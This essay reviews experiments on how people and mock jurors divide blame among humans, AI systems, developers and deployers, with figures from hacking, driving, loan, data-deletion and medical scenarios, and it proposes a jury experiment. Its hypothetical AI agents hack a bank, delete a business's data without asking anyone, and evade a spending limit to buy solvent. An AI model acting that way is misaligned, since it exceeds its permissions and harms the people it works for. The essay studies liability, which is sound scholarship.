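| Make money quickly | Human | AI system | 50.9 | 79.5 |
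| Make money quickly | AI system | Human | 92.7 | 27.4 |

When the instruction was to hack the bank, people rated the human as more responsible in either role. When the instruction was vague, they rated whoever decided on the crime as more responsible, but they gave a human who made that decision 92.7 and an AI system only 79.5. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system that follows orders as lacking autonomy, while a human could have refused.

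### Adding a developer

Another 160 people read stories that included the developer. In the medium-agency version, the developer had skipped safety tests that might have caught the problem, and Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI system worked. People rated the developer at 81.8, the AI system at 73.3 and Brown at 38.1. In the low-agency version, the developer had found the danger in testing and released the system anyway. People rated the developer at 77.9, which is not significantly different from 81.8, so the developer's rating hardly depended on how much the AI system had decided for itself.

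Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer takes responsibility away from the user but not from the AI system, because the medium-agency rating for Brown, the user, fell from 50.9 to 38.1 while the AI system's did not change significantly. But the story with the developer also left out a paragraph about Brown's political campaign, so the developer may not account for the whole drop. In their first experiment, 50 people read a story with neither that paragraph nor a developer and rated Brown at 42.2, only about four points higher than in the story with the developer. However, the story with the developer also made Brown look careless, which should have raised his rating.

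A final experiment, more worrying for courts, described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown's rating in the medium-agency condition was only 25, although he had given the same vague instruction. A company's lawyer might therefore reduce the company's share of the blame just by describing the agent as a collection of components.

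### Drivers and their cars

The best-known experiments on this subject concern cars that a human and a machine drive together. Awad and Levine (2020) ran five of them, using invented crashes that killed a pedestrian. One driver had the main job, and the other had to step in if the first made a mistake.

When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one, whether human or machine. In the first experiment, with 786 people, a machine that wrongly swerved into the pedestrian got an average rating of 84 out of 100 for blame and causation, and a human who did the same got 87. But when the main driver made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, people rated the human higher. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the research, give the averages:

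| Main driver | Backup driver | Human's rating | Machine's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 73 | 57 |

The machine did much more of the driving in the second car, but its rating was only four points higher. The gap was larger in the second experiment, 59.5 against 48.5, so autonomy probably has some effect. A fully automated car got 75.6, but the human in that car had no task to fail at, so the rating also reflects who made the mistake.

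The tendency to blame the human more was weakest in the final and most representative experiment. After adjusting for whether the human or the machine was the main driver, the gap in blame was about 17 points in each of the first two experiments, about 11 when 375 people read realistic newspaper articles, and only 2.6 when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read similar articles. The last gap is statistically significant but small. Awad and Levine warn that juries may let carmakers off too lightly when both drivers make mistakes, and the first experiments support this warning much better than the last one. The *Benavides* jury also put more of the blame on the driver, though perhaps with good reason.

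A later experiment shows why people's judgments of blame can't settle how responsibility should be divided. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people about a car that had driven itself for a long time and then suddenly told the driver to take over. In different versions, the driver was paying attention, had chosen to do something else, or had drifted into thought.

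People recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they didn't hold the driver less responsible for it. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car's responsibility about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points below. Whether the driver had chosen the distraction made no significant difference. If people should answer only for what they could control, as Beckers and colleagues argue, many of these ratings were too harsh.

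### A human paired with an AI system

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues reported a similar pattern in office work in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (April 2026). They ran four experiments with 1,801 people in total. In the first, 302 people imagined approving bank loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit then found their team responsible for discriminatory lending, but nothing indicated which of the two had made the mistake. Each person rated their own responsibility on a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible").

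People paired with an AI system rated themselves at 47.8 on average, and those paired with a colleague at 40.8, a small gap of 0.24 standard deviations. In the other three experiments, the gap was between 9 and 14 points, or 0.40 to 0.71 standard deviations. It appeared whether people judged themselves or somebody else, and whether the team had falsified clients' finances or merely put wrong numbers on files.

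"AI-induced human responsibility" is relative to working with human colleagues, and doesn't mean that the human always gets the larger share. In the first experiment, people paired with an AI system still placed their own share of responsibility slightly below the midpoint.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. They suggest that people assume instructions and built-in restrictions confine an AI system, and so see its human teammate as the one who could have acted differently. In the second experiment, people rated the human as more autonomous when the teammate was an AI system, and this statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point rise in responsibility. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it, so they can't establish that it caused the rise. They also did not preregister the experiments, and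 all four involved bank loans.

This is some of the best evidence that blame follows autonomy, but it concerns the autonomy people imagine, because the stories gave few details about what the AI system was free to do. Jurors who made the same assumption could hold the employee in the solvent case responsible for an agent that had far more freedom than they thought.

### When jurors cannot blame the machine

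Most of these experiments let people blame an AI system, but a real jury can't make an AI system pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people divide fault when they can no longer assign any to the AI system. In the preregistered experiment, 199 US mock jurors each judged two cases from a set of four, one of which involved an AI system that deleted a business's data. The jurors learned simple legal tests of fault, then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that the AI system could not legally be at fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three.

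In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. Their comments show that they disagreed about what its autonomy meant. One juror gave the system 65% of the fault because it had deleted data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35% but thought the system could delete files only because the deployer's settings allowed it to.

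In 97 judgments, jurors gave the AI system some fault. In 71 of these, the victim or the user got a larger share in the second round, which would not have happened if the deployer had simply taken over the AI system's share. In many cases, jurors had scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 judgments the victim or user got more than proportional scaling would explain.

Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript began with the same division: 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI system. The table applies their second answers to damages of $300,000, with each defendant paying only its own share.

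| Victim | Deployer | User | Deployer pays | Victim recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 55% | 35% | $165,000 | $270,000 |
| 12% | 47% | 41% | $141,000 | $264,000 |
| 25% | 30% | 45% | $90,000 | $225,000 |

The jurors agreed on the AI system's share, but the amount the deployer owed still varied by $75,000. If an expert gave jurors a figure for an agent's share, they could disagree in the same way unless the judge also told them who should bear that share.

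The experiment also suggests that jurors are better at ranking parties by fault than at judging how much their fault differs. The jurors said whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and had been able to prevent it. Among parties that had contributed unintentionally, those with more of the last two features (duty and ability) received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when two parties had the same features, their shares of fault were within ten points of each other in only 37% of comparisons.

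Even when an AI system only gives advice, a doctor's response to it can affect whether people hold the doctor liable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation before a patient came to harm. According to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, the US evidence shows that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting such advice. The system's autonomy is the same whether the doctor accepts or rejects its advice, so it can't explain the difference.

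### Why the results conflict

| Experiments | Setting | What the human did | Form of answer | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carro and Lagnado, medium agency | Bank hacking | Gave a vague, harmless instruction | Separate ratings | AI system rated higher |
| Awad and Levine, both at fault | Driving | Made or missed a mistake | Separate ratings | Human rated higher |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Bank loans | Unknown | One slider between two teammates | Human gets more than with a human teammate |
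| Nguyen and colleagues | Four kinds of harm | Varied | Shares adding up to 100% | AI system gets nothing in three-quarters of judgments |

The human's conduct probably explains much of the conflict. People put more blame on the AI system when the human did nothing clearly wrong. They tended to put more on the human when both did something wrong, or when nobody knew who had. The story in which Brown went shopping is an exception, since he carelessly left the AI system unsupervised and still got a much lower blame rating than it did, though his lapse was minor compared with robbing a bank.

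The results also depend on how people are asked to answer. When they rate each party separately, they can hold everyone highly responsible, and in the story with the developer the three ratings added up to 193. These ratings also don't seem to have a true zero. In Awad and Levine's second experiment, people gave the passenger in a fully automated car about 33 points when the car failed to swerve, even though the passenger had no control over it.

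That makes it risky to convert ratings into money. In the medium-agency story, the AI system's rating of 79.5 is 61% of the two ratings combined, which would make its share of the cleaner's damages $183,000. If people give about 30 points to anyone involved, subtracting 30 from both ratings raises the AI system's share to 70%, or $211,000.

The AI system got almost 80 points in the bank experiment but usually nothing from Nguyen and colleagues' jurors, perhaps because the jurors could blame a deployer instead. The bank story at first had no company behind the AI system. But the AI system's rating stayed high even after the researchers added a developer, so the jurors' having some training in what legal fault means may matter more.

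The setting could also matter, because most people know what a driver is supposed to do and fewer know what a bank expects of someone who works with an AI system. But the setting can't explain everything, because Nguyen and colleagues cite driving experiments by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

The solvent case could fit either pattern without any change in the agent's autonomy. The company's lawyer would compare it to Brown's vague request, since the company wanted solvent and the agent chose to evade the limit. The developer's lawyer would argue that the company was like a backup driver who wasn't watching.

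### An experiment with the solvent case

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment is the closest to what courts need, but it had no autonomy score. It also had no separate developer, because the researchers expect developers and deployers to settle their shares by contract. A better test would give mock jurors the solvent case and have them divide the $300,000 among the developer, the building company and the employee, with no share for the agent.

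All the jurors would read the same account of the ten orders. A third would see no autonomy score, a third would hear an expert who had inspected the agent's code score its autonomy at 4 out of 10, and a third would hear the expert score it at 7. Both scores would be defensible, since the two experts in the earlier code-inspection example reached them from the same code. Half of each group would read that the company had switched off a limit on total spending, and the other half that the developer had never offered one.

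If jurors' percentages had a standard deviation of 25 points, about 400 people in each of the three score groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift, worth $15,000. Some participants should deliberate in groups, as real juries do. The researchers could also show participants how their percentages turn into payments. That would probably distort the results only slightly, since learning such rules moved Nguyen and colleagues' jurors across a legal threshold in ten of 258 judgments.

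If jurors who saw a score of 7 charged the developer $30,000 more or less than jurors who saw a 4, the choice of expert would have caused the difference, because everyone's conduct was the same in both cases. The case for showing juries a score would be much stronger if the average charge was similar under both scores, jurors who saw either score agreed with each other more than jurors who saw none, and all three groups still charged the company more when it had switched off the limit.
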